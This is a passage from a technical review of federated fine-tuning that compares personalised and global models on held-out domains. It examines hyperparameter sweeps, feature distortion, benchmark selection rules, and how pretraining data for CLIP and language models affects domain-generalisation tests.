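None of the studies discussed here compares participants' personalised models with a global model on data from real sites or people left out of training. Li and colleagues tested only the global model at Yale, and Kong and colleagues tested only FedOT's shared classifier on left-out writers. Yashwanth and colleagues' iNaturalist test comes closest, because its held-out clients have uneven numbers of images and species. They describe the split as imitating many separate devices but do not say whether each client is one person.

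Abdisarabshali and colleagues also use a version of iNaturalist in which clients have naturally occurring data, but they hold out classes rather than users. With 100 clients, BLEND scores 87.0 on clients' own classes and 49.8 on unseen classes, while MMA+FedAvg scores 70.0 and 50.1. With 200 clients, BLEND scores 85.6 and 43.2, while MMA+FedAvg scores 64.1 and 43.5. BLEND's gain on clients' own classes is larger than on the ten standard datasets, but it loses the small lead it had there on unseen classes. pFedMoAP trails PromptFL on unseen classes by 6.1 points with 100 clients and by 11.7 with 200.

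One could run the missing test on the same data by keeping a tenth of the users out of training, testing each participant's personalised model on the held-out users' pictures, and comparing the average score with the global model's.

### Agreement with the tests on left-out domains

The results on new classes mostly agree with those on left-out domains. Methods that fit each client's data closely lose a lot on both, as pFedMe does on Office-Home and private prompts do on new classes. Methods that stay close to the shared model, such as FedOA and BLEND, lose about a point or less.

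On DomainNet, the better global model beats every personalised method except HiLoRA on new clients, much as it does on left-out domains. On CIFAR-100, where clients differ only in their labels, personalised methods often give new clients a better start. But those clients have their own labelled examples, and their images come from the same pool as the participants' images. Neither is true of a new domain in a leave-one-out test.

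## Experiments that vary how far each client adapts

Most comparisons so far are between complete methods, which differ in several ways at once. Yashwanth and colleagues plot each method as one point, with accuracy on participants' data on one axis and accuracy on held-out data on the other. Their method, PEP-FedPT, is nearest the top right corner on all four datasets. But it also uses each client's label frequencies, which its rivals do not, so the plot cannot show how much of any difference comes from personalisation.

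A sweep changes one quantity, such as the weight of a penalty or the size of a private adapter, and keeps the rest fixed. If the score on a client's own data rises and the score elsewhere falls as that quantity grows, the quantity is very likely the cause. A sweep can also start at zero adaptation, where the personalised model is the global model, to measure how the held-out gap grows. The worked model of partial personalisation predicts a gap that is tiny at first and grows with the square of the adaptation.

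### Prompt tuning at several learning rates

The most detailed sweep is in *Profit*, a Google benchmark by Collins, Wu and colleagues (2023). It used the eight-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a language model from 2022. The model stayed frozen, and clients trained only a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors placed in front of the input text. The prompt had ten vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 40,960 trainable parameters.

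The data came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of 1,761 language tasks in 76 types. Collins and colleagues dropped four types, reserved seven for choosing settings and seven for the final test, and trained on the other 58. They divided the training data among 3,520 clients in three different ways, each giving every client about 1,200 examples.

| Difference between clients | Average tasks per client | Average task types per client |
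|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 118 | 1 |
| Low | 640 | 50 |

In the first stage, 32 clients took part in each round. FedAvg ran for 300 rounds, and in each round the clients made 16 local updates each before the server combined the results. With FedSGD, each client sent back a single gradient per round, so training ran for 4,800 rounds to cover the same number of examples.

In the second stage, each of 32 test clients copied the finished global prompt and fine-tuned it on 256 of its own examples for up to 100 epochs. During fine-tuning, Collins and colleagues repeatedly scored every client's prompt using ROUGE-L, which compares word sequences with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured personalisation by the prompt's score on the client's own test examples (the local score) and robustness by its score on 2,048 examples from all the test clients (the global score).

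Collins and colleagues describe robustness as not forgetting what the model learned in federated training. But the global test set contains only task types that no training client had, so the global score is closer to a measure of performance on held-out tasks than of forgetting. Some of the test examples share the task type of the client personalising the model, which probably makes personalisation look less harmful than it would on task types new to every client.

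The learning rate strongly affected how much global performance clients lost as they adapted. At a rate of about 0.3, clients reached an average local score of 0.32 within 10 epochs, but their global score fell to 0.15. At a rate of 0.01, they needed 64 epochs to reach the same local score, and their global score never fell below 0.19. The number of epochs is therefore a poor measure of how far a client has adapted. A client with too little computing power to run many epochs also loses more global performance for the same local gain.

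Two simple changes reduced that price when clients could afford only 10 epochs. The first penalises the squared distance between the client's prompt $P_i$ and the global prompt $P_g$. The second lets the client train freely and then interpolates between the two prompts:

$$P_\alpha = \alpha P_i + (1-\alpha) P_g, \qquad \alpha \in \{0, 0.1, \dots, 1\}$$

Either change, or both together, gave a better combination of local and global scores than plain fine-tuning. Interpolation is convenient because the client trains once and can then try any value of $\alpha$. Freezing eight of the ten prompt vectors did not help.

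The starting prompt also shifted the whole curve, so part of a personalised model's performance on new tasks is determined before any client personalises. FedAvg did best when clients used Adam, which rescales each step, instead of plain gradient descent. Gradients were about a thousand times smaller than the prompt, so plain gradient descent hardly moved it. FedAvg with Adam also generally beat FedSGD, mostly through higher global scores, although FedSGD did better in one of the two runs with the most varied clients. Centralised training reached a lower training loss than FedAvg but gave a worse curve.

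During personalisation, the global scores of the best clients barely changed, while those of the worst dropped sharply, so a newcomer that borrowed a random member's prompt would run a bigger risk than the average curve suggests. When clients had 64 training examples instead of 256, even their local scores eventually fell, as the worked model predicts once a client starts to fit noise.

Collins and colleagues also tested a "genie" that chose, for every input, whichever of the global and personalised prompts scored higher. Both scores rose, and the trade-off disappeared. This is too optimistic a target, because the genie's choice depends on knowing the correct answer. If two prompts each got half the questions right by independent guessing, at least one would be right on three quarters of them, but no real selection rule could achieve that gain.

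### Sweeps in FedOA, FedDPA and BLEND

*Federated Adapter on Foundation Models* tests FedOA, the language method with a penalty on feature distance, at different values of the penalty's weight $\lambda$. It reports scores on reading comprehension, the task family left out of training, where the global model scores 66.17.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
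| Personalised models, average | 61.14 | 66.16 | 67.61 | 69.05 | 69.90 |
| Gap to the global model | −5.03 | −0.01 | +1.44 | +2.88 | +3.73 |

The steady rise is good evidence that weak penalties cause losses on a new task. The upper end is harder to explain. A very strong penalty should make a client's features match the global model's and bring the score back to about 66, but at $\lambda = 2$ the score is almost four points above that and still rising. It may fall at larger weights. Another possibility is that the private adapter, which follows a global adapter that changes every round, ends up as a kind of average of several versions of it and does better than the latest one.

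The sweep covers one task family and includes no scores on the clients' own tasks, so it shows only one side of the trade-off. The local gain was about two points at $\lambda = 0.5$, but it is unknown whether any of that gain remains at $\lambda = 2$.

Yang and colleagues report both scores for FedDPA-T, which mixes a global and a local adapter, but they tried only three values of the local weight $\alpha$. The global model can serve as a fourth setting, $\alpha = 0$, because it is the same as FedDPA-T without the local adapter.

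| Local weight $\alpha$ | 0 (global model) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own task, first federation | 77.50 | 79.69 | 80.22 | 79.88 |
| All tasks, first federation | 77.50 | 75.85 | 75.47 | 75.01 |
| Own task, second federation | 72.07 | 75.33 | 74.10 | 74.04 |
| All tasks, second federation | 72.07 | 71.27 | 70.72 | 69.95 |

Most of the change happens between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, where there are no measurements. In the first federation, going from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the all-task score by 0.8 points and barely changes the own-task score. In the second, both scores are best at 0.3, so a higher weight doesn't help and the best value may be lower still. Yang and colleagues also use $\alpha$ as the upper limit on the local adapter's weight at test time, so the sweep changes both how the adapter trains and how much the finished model uses it.

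BLEND, the CLIP method with one private adapter, has the most complete set of sweeps. Abdisarabshali and colleagues varied the private adapter's rank, which limits how much the adapter can learn, and kept the adapter's mixing weight at 9%. The first row below is the fully averaged version.

| Private adapter | Own classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| None (all parts shared) | 83.4 | 75.4 |
| Rank 4 | 90.0 | 75.0 |
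| Rank 16 | 91.0 | 74.9 |
| Rank 64 | 92.1 | 74.6 |
| Rank 256 | 92.9 | 74.6 |
| Full rank | 93.0 | 74.5 |

The smallest private adapter raises accuracy on clients' own classes by 6.6 points and lowers it on unseen classes by 0.4 points. Going from rank 4 to full rank adds another three points on clients' own classes and loses about half a point on unseen ones. The spread over random seeds suggests an uncertainty of roughly 0.1 points in each average, so the overall decline on unseen classes is probably real, while the small changes between neighbouring ranks may be noise. The effect also varies by dataset. On satellite images, accuracy on unseen classes falls from 78.7% at rank 4 to 76.2% at full rank, whereas on human actions it is slightly higher at full rank.

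A bigger push towards personalisation does much more harm to accuracy on unseen classes. When Abdisarabshali and colleagues added a separate loss that trains the private branch directly, accuracy on clients' own classes rose by 0.65 points and accuracy on unseen classes fell by 3.7. The private branch sits on top of the shared image encoder, so this loss probably changed the shared adapters too.

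The private-branch weight that gave the highest harmonic mean of the two scores rose from 3% when clients had similar mixes of classes to 9% when the mixes were extremely lopsided. In the worked model, the best degree of personalisation also grows as clients differ more.

### Do local updates distort pretrained features?

A common explanation for worse performance outside a client's own data is that local training damages useful features of the pretrained model. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues made this argument about ordinary fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). A tiny linear model shows how this can happen.

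Suppose the pretrained model computes a feature $z = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and a last layer multiplies it by $v$, which starts at 1. The correct output in every domain is $2(x_1 + x_2)$. A client's inputs all have $x_2 = 0$, and a new domain's inputs all have $x_1 = 0$.

- If the client trains only $v$, it reaches 2 and the model is right everywhere.
- If it trains $v$ and the feature weights together in small steps, $v$ and $b_1$ both grow to about 1.41. Nothing in the client's data changes $b_2$, which stays at 1. The model is perfect for the client but answers $1.41x_2$ in the new domain, where the right answer is $2x_2$.

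In the second case, training changed the feature weight that the client uses but not the other, so the last layer no longer suits both. The remedy would be to keep the features fixed and adapt only the last layer.

Personalisation often differs from this case, though, because a client starts from a trained global model and its data require a different answer from other data. Suppose $v$ starts at the right value, 2, and this one client needs the answer $3x_1$. Training only $v$ raises it to 3, so the prediction on the new domain becomes $3x_2$ instead of $2x_2$. Training everything together gives $v \approx 2.2$ and $b_1 \approx 1.36$, and the prediction becomes $2.2x_2$, which is much closer to $2x_2$. Here the change to the last layer causes the error, and training the features as well reduces it.

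*Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026) has evidence of this second kind of damage. On CIFAR-100 with lopsided class mixes, two existing methods gained 7.1 to 13.4 points on clients' own distributions and lost 7.0 to 13.2 points of global accuracy. Recognition beyond the local data weakened substantially even when only the classifier was adapted, so feature distortion can't be the whole explanation. But the test concerns classes that other clients hold, and gives little evidence about a new visual style.

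*The Risk of Federated Learning to Skew Fine-Tuning Features*, by Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024), is the main federated study of feature distortion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to label Amazon reviews as positive, negative or neutral, and tested the shared model on three other sentiment datasets. They used the Dirichlet parameter to vary how unevenly labels were distributed across clients, but did not vary how far clients personalised.

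| Test data (full fine-tuning) | Labels fairly even (10) | Labels very uneven (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| DynaSent (adversarial sentences) | 41.8 | 37.9 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 50.9 | 40.4 |
| SST (film reviews) | 72.3 | 60.0 |

Accuracy on the training domain held up while accuracy elsewhere dropped by 4 to 12 points. Du and colleagues also measured how widely the classifier-layer features spread across directions. With LoRA, the largest singular value, which corresponds to the strongest direction, grew from about 0.06 to about 0.5 of the total as the labels became more uneven. The features collapsed towards a single direction, and the model moved further from its pretrained weights.

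This fits the distortion account, but other causes could produce the same numbers. With three labels split very unevenly across clients, many clients see mostly one label. A shared model that favoured the most common Amazon label could keep its Amazon score and lose accuracy on datasets with a different label balance. Separate scores for each label would help to distinguish this effect from distortion.

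The language experiments with FedOA point in the same direction. The private adapters of pFedMe and PERADA drifted steadily away from the global model's features during training, and both methods lost heavily on reading comprehension. FedOA's adapters stayed close to those features, and it avoided such losses. This link between drift and performance is a correlation across a few methods, but FedOA's penalty sweep makes it more convincing because the penalty acts directly on features.

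Abdisarabshali and colleagues' BLEND scored 72.4% on unseen classes with a distillation loss that holds the shared image features close to CLIP's originals, against 74.6% with its usual loss, which lets the features move as long as images and class names stay aligned. Some movement away from the pretrained model is evidently useful, which counts against the strictest version of the account, that pretrained features are always best for unseen data. To separate the effects of personalising the encoder and the classifier, one could personalise only the encoder in one sweep and only the classifier in another, and score both on a left-out domain.

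### Tuning on held-out data and the cost of small steps

A sweep becomes less trustworthy when researchers use it to pick the setting for their main results. Collins and colleagues handled this best, by tuning on clients whose task types appear in neither the training nor the test data. Yang and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$ for one federation and 0.3 for the other, the values with the highest own-task test scores. Swapping the two values would cut FedDPA-T's gain over the global model from 2.7 to 2.2 points in the first federation and from 3.3 to 2.0 in the second.

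FedOA's $\lambda$ of 0.5 was not the best value on the held-out task, so it doesn't seem to have come from the sweep. For BLEND, Abdisarabshali and colleagues first found the best settings on test data, then repeated the search on separate validation data and got the same result. This suggests that the choice did not depend on the particular test images. But a harmonic mean requires a score on unseen classes, so the validation data must have included some. A hospital choosing a setting for a domain it has never seen has no such data and would have to set aside one of its known domains for tuning instead.

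None of these sweeps establishes whether there is a range over which personalisation causes no loss. The loss at BLEND's first step is small, as the worked model predicts, but it is still 0.4 points. FedDPA-T's sweep skips the relevant range, and FedOA's lacks the own-task scores. A plateau in the harmonic mean would not prove that such a range exists, because the mean can stay level while one score rises and the other falls.

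Noise makes a small loss of accuracy hard to detect. On a typical dataset, BLEND's accuracy on unseen classes varies by about 0.35 points between seeds, so detecting a true loss of 0.1 points at twice the standard error would take about 100 runs per setting. Interpolating after training takes much less compute, because every value of $\alpha$ uses the same pair of trained models and most of the variation between runs cancels. Testing values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.2 on a left-out domain would cover the range where clients could personalise without losing accuracy there.

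## Checks on the benchmarks and the pretraining data

Federated studies took the leave-one-domain-out test from domain generalisation, a field whose researchers have long worried about tuning on held-out data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets. It compares eight specialised methods with plain training on the pooled domains, giving every method the same tuning, to measure how much the specialised methods gain.

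For each left-out domain, they tried 20 random settings per method, then repeated the whole study three times, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. They chose among the 20 settings in three ways:

- Training-domain validation uses the score on data held back from the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation leaves out each training domain in turn and uses the average score on the omitted ones.
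- Oracle selection uses the score on part of the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this valid, but it shows what peeking is worth.

| Selection rule | Plain training | IRM | Best special method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 |

No special method beat plain training by as much as a point, and the ranking changed with the selection rule. IRM, a method for learning features for which the same classifier works best in every domain, trailed plain training by a point under training-domain validation but led by 0.3 under oracle selection. The reversal comes from one synthetic dataset, Coloured MNIST, where the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. Oracle selection raised IRM's score on that dataset from 51.8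 to 70.2. On the other six datasets, IRM still trailed by about 1.8 points under oracle selection.

With plain training, peeking raised scores by about two points on average. It raised them by 5.5 points on TerraIncognita but changed them by at most 0.4 points on VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet.

Choosing a setting by its test score also favours settings that scored well by luck. If 20 settings are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best will look about 1.9 points better than the average. With 11 settings, the number that Wu and colleagues tried for their smoothing coefficient, the gap is about 1.6 points.

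*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that DomainBed may understate how well existing methods perform, because accuracy on training-domain validation data often disagrees with accuracy on the test domain. The criticism of the ranking is fair, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that some methods might beat plain training if they used equally strong networks and data augmentation. But a hospital preparing for an unknown newcomer also has no data from the new domain to tune on.

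### A federated DomainBed

Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization*, ran a federated benchmark of 14 methods on seven datasets with 100 clients. They held out one domain for validation and another for testing. They also varied how domains were spread across clients, from an even mixture at every client to domains kept as separate as possible.

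FedAvg was hard to beat on new domains. On PACS it scored 95% to 96% and matched or beat every other method. On iWildCam, which has wildlife pictures from 243 training locations, its score fell from 0.34 with pooled data to 0.30 when domains were evenly mixed across clients and 0.20 when they were separated, but no method beat it by more than 0.01. FedAvg did much worse on two datasets that test subgroups already present in training. On CelebA, a set of face pictures, it scored 0.45 with separated domains, while AFL, which gives more weight to clients on which the model performs poorly, scored 0.83.

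All 14 methods produce a single global model, so the benchmark cannot measure the gap between personalised and global models on held-out domains. Its results suggest that FedAvg is a fair global baseline for new domains, at least with few clients. In a separate test on smaller datasets, accuracy fell from 90% to as low as 10% as the number of clients rose from 1 to 200.

Bai and colleagues also check whether a left-out domain is really new. They divide the score of a model trained without that domain by the score of a model also trained on part of it. A ratio of one means that training on the domain brings no benefit, and this is the ratio for FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset. Kong and colleagues used only four FEMNIST writers, so their left-out writer may have been less familiar to the model. Even so, the FEMNIST losses that dominate their average are doubtful evidence about a real change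 of domain.

### Drawings in the pretraining data

A foundation model may have been pretrained on data from a domain that is new to every client. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways test information can leak into the standard test: pretraining on labelled ImageNet photos, and oracle selection (choosing a model by its results on the test domain). The paper recommends using several test domains, and either pretraining without labels or training from scratch. Training from scratch doesn't suit federated fine-tuning, which starts from a pretrained model. The leak is probably larger with CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned web images.

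Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) measured this effect by controlling which images CLIP was pretrained on. They started from LAION-400M, an open collection of web images with captions, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million images. They labelled 19,000 by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and flat graphics) or ambiguous, and used most of the labels to train classifiers to sort the remaining images. A strict threshold gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

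One study trained CLIP models from scratch on different samples of 57 million images and tested them on cleaned versions of ImageNet variants and DomainNet.

| Pretraining images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

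CLIP models pretrained without renditions lost more than half of their accuracy on renditions and none on natural images. The relative loss was similar for pretraining sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect a similar loss at larger scales. Natural images helped a little, since models that started with more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

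Experiments on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet hold out domains such as sketches, clip art and paintings. When sketches are held out, the clients never train on them, but CLIP was probably pretrained on millions of drawings. The domains also overlap. In several DomainNet domains, including photographs and clip art, at least 5% of the images are of the opposite type (drawings among photographs, or the reverse), so a client assigned photographs may also hold some drawings.

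### Images that CLIP already matches to their labels

The experiment with renditions involved no fine-tuning. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on several domains and tested on a left-out one. Before fine-tuning, they used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, to measure the cosine similarity between each test image's vector and the text vector of its correct label. They discarded images scoring below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where images often contained the label as text. They counted the remaining images as aligned with pretraining if they scored at least 0.21 and as misaligned otherwise.

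The scores below are averages over five datasets from DomainBed.

| Model | Aligned images | Misaligned images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot OpenCLIP | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Also trained on the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

CLIPood, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one, scored 27.6 points lower on misaligned images than on aligned ones. The model that also trained on the test domain dropped by 15.2 points, so more than half of CLIPood's drop probably occurred because the misaligned images are harder. CLIPood trailed that model by 6.3 points on aligned images and 18.7 on misaligned ones. Without TerraIncognita, these gaps shrink to 0.4 and 7.6 points.

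The split does not measure exposure directly. Teterwak and colleagues also found each test image's nearest neighbour in LAION-400M, but similarity to that neighbour predicted accuracy only weakly. How well CLIP had matched the image to its label was a better predictor. They chose the threshold of 0.21 because accuracy starts to rise there, so some drop between the two groups was certain and only its size is informative.

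These results also update DomainBed's conclusion. CORAL, the best specialised method under training-domain validation in 2020, scored 65.0 here, about the same as plain fine-tuning. But CLIPood beat plain fine-tuning by 12.6 points, and plain fine-tuning fell below zero-shot OpenCLIP. When the pretrained model is strong, keeping the fine-tuned model close to it seems to help far more than aligning the training domains. The comparison is less strict than DomainBed's because Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings instead of a common hyperparameter search.

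Qi and colleagues' zero-shot scores showed how much familiarity varies within DomainNet, and *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy on DomainNet's Quickdraw doodles is only 13.7%. Satellite images would be another useful test because *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the kinds of data that models like CLIP handle badly.

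### Language models and the 2026 cross-domain benchmark

The same problem applies to language models. Leaving out sentiment, for example, removes it from the clients' data but not from any data the base model was trained on earlier. Datasets such as SNLI and SST-2 were public for years before Meta released LLaMA, and a model tuned to follow general instructions may already have been trained on entailment, sentiment and reading comprehension. It is unclear whether FedOA's experiment began from Alpaca-LoRA's weights, so it is also unclear how new the left-out tasks were to its model.

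None of the language studies discussed here has measured the base model's prior exposure to the left-out tasks. Oh and Bui warn that contamination can corrupt benchmark results even outside federated learning and is hard to detect without access to the training data, but they do not measure it for the tasks used in federated tests. A direct test would instruction-tune the same base model twice, with and without the left-out task family, and run federated fine-tuning from each version.

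A benchmark from the company Sherpa.ai gives some indirect evidence and an independent check on the global baseline. In *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nine models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of medical exam questions and two of financial sentiment. They split each dataset among five clients and compared FedAvg with centralised training and with clients that trained alone, using four epochs in every case. The table shows accuracy with LoRA, averaged over the nine models tested in medicine and the seven tested in finance.

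| Dataset | Local-only | Federated | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 53.3 | 63.0 | 63.7 |
| MedMCQA | 51.2 | 66.1 | 68.3 |
| Financial PhraseBank | 63.3 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| FiQA-SA | 69.9 | 89.6 | 89.1 |

The federated model was within about two points of centralised training on every dataset and beat local-only models by 10 to 21 points. The MedMCQA gap to centralised training may be smaller than reported. One model's federated LoRA score, 52.7, is identical to its score with a different adapter and 11.5 points below its score with a compressed version of LoRA, so it is probably a misprint. Without that model, the gap is about one point. These results support using FedAvg with LoRA as a baseline and suggest that averaging error need not lower scores much.

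The benchmarks provide little evidence about how personalised and global models compare on unseen domains, because every test set comes from the same dataset as the training data and no method personalises a federated model. The differences between clients are also artificial. In the medical datasets, clients differ in how often the correct answer is A, B, C or D, which has little to do with how real hospitals differ. A model trained on a client where C is usually right may learn to favour C, which probably makes local-only training look worse than it would in practice. The results also come from only one random seed, so small differences could be noise.

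Comparing two of the base models gives indirect evidence on the effect of prior tuning. On MedQA, II-Medical-8B, which its developers specialised for medicine, beat the general Qwen3-8B by 10.5 points when clients trained alone but by only 3.1 points after federated training. Prior tuning on a subject may therefore matter most when clients have little data. But another medical model, FineMedLM-o1, did worse than Qwen3-8B in both settings, and without zero-shot scores it is impossible to tell how well any of these models did on MedQA before clients tuned them.

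### Few domains, few clients and small models

The leave-one-out tests of personalised models cover a handful of domains or task families, mostly with three to six clients. The language experiments use models of at most nine billion parameters, which are much weaker than the strongest systems of 2026. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because every client needs a copy of the weights to train an adapter, and developers generally do not release the weights of the strongest systems.

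The 2026 benchmark shows no sign that model size changes the benefit of federation, though it covers only a narrow range of sizes. On MedQA with LoRA, federated training beat local training by 10.5 points for the smallest model and 9.7 for the largest. None of these studies tested whether the held-out gap changes with model size.

Oh and Bui rated twelve wider benchmarks, six of them federated. None of the six directly measures how much performance a personalised model loses outside its own domain. Five allow a partial estimate. The sixth, PFLlib, does not cover this loss at all, although it is about personalisation. Two centralised benchmarks, DecodingTrust and TrustLLM, measure performance outside a model's domain, but they require direct access to the model. Oh and Bui acknowledge that their ratings involve judgement.

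### How each flaw affects a held-out gap

The best defence of these benchmarks is that a held-out gap compares two models with the same pretrained weights. Whatever CLIP already knew about sketches, both models started with it, so exposure should cancel out. A simple decomposition shows why it cancels only partly. Write a model's score on the left-out domain as

$$s = z + l - f$$

where $z$ is the zero-shot score, $l$ is the gain from what the model learned from the participants, and $f$ is the loss from what it forgot. With $p$ for the personalised models and $g$ for the global one, the held-out gap is

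$$(l_p - l_g) - (f_p - f_g)$$

The zero-shot score $z$ drops out of the formula, but it still limits the other terms. A model cannot gain much when $z$ is near 100% or forget much when $z$ is near chance. The gap therefore mostly reflects differences in forgetting if the domain is familiar to the pretrained model, and differences in what the two models learned if the domain is new to it.

Teterwak and colleagues' results fit this account. Plain fine-tuning scored 7.9 points below the zero-shot model on aligned images and 1.1 points below it on misaligned ones. Some of this difference comes from how the images were split, since the aligned group contains the images that OpenCLIP handles best.

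Personalised models usually trail the global model on held-out data, so the table gives each flaw's likely effect on that deficit.

| Flaw | Likely effect on the deficit |
|---|---|
| Tuning only the personalised method on the left-out domain | Shrinks it and can reverse it |
| Tuning on participants' validation data | Inflates it by favouring strong local fitting |
| A badly tuned or badly averaged global baseline | Shrinks it and can reverse it |
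| A domain that the pretrained model already handles almost perfectly | Shrinks it towards zero |
| A domain or task that the pretrained model knows well but imperfectly | Inflates it for methods that move far from the pretrained model |
| Four to six domains or tasks | No consistent effect, but chance can reverse the sign |
| Few clients, each with plenty of data | Probably shrinks it |
| Small base models | Unknown |

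The entry on few clients relies on FedOA's experiment, in which every personalised method did worse relative to the global model with 30 clients than with six. The effect of using a small base model could plausibly go either way, because a larger model has more knowledge to lose but the same fine-tuning may disturb it less.

Some researchers accept the flaws but argue that the tests are still worth running. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls benchmarking domain generalisation contradictory, since a domain stops being unseen once researchers evaluate on it, but adds that they still need some way to monitor progress. Teterwak and colleagues defend starting from CLIP as the more realistic setting, against the advice of Yu, Zhang and colleagues. A new member of a federation will indeed get a pretrained model and will not care whether its accuracy comes from pretraining or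 from the other members.

This defence works if the newcomer's data are as familiar to the pretrained model as the benchmark's. Private clinical notes are much less likely than sketches to be on the web, so a hospital may gain less from pretraining than the benchmarks suggest. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could collect a few labelled ones, so medical images from different hospitals would make a more realistic test. Bai and colleagues' benchmark includes Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. But FedAvg already scores 95% on the left-out hospital, which leaves little room to show whether a personalised model would do better.
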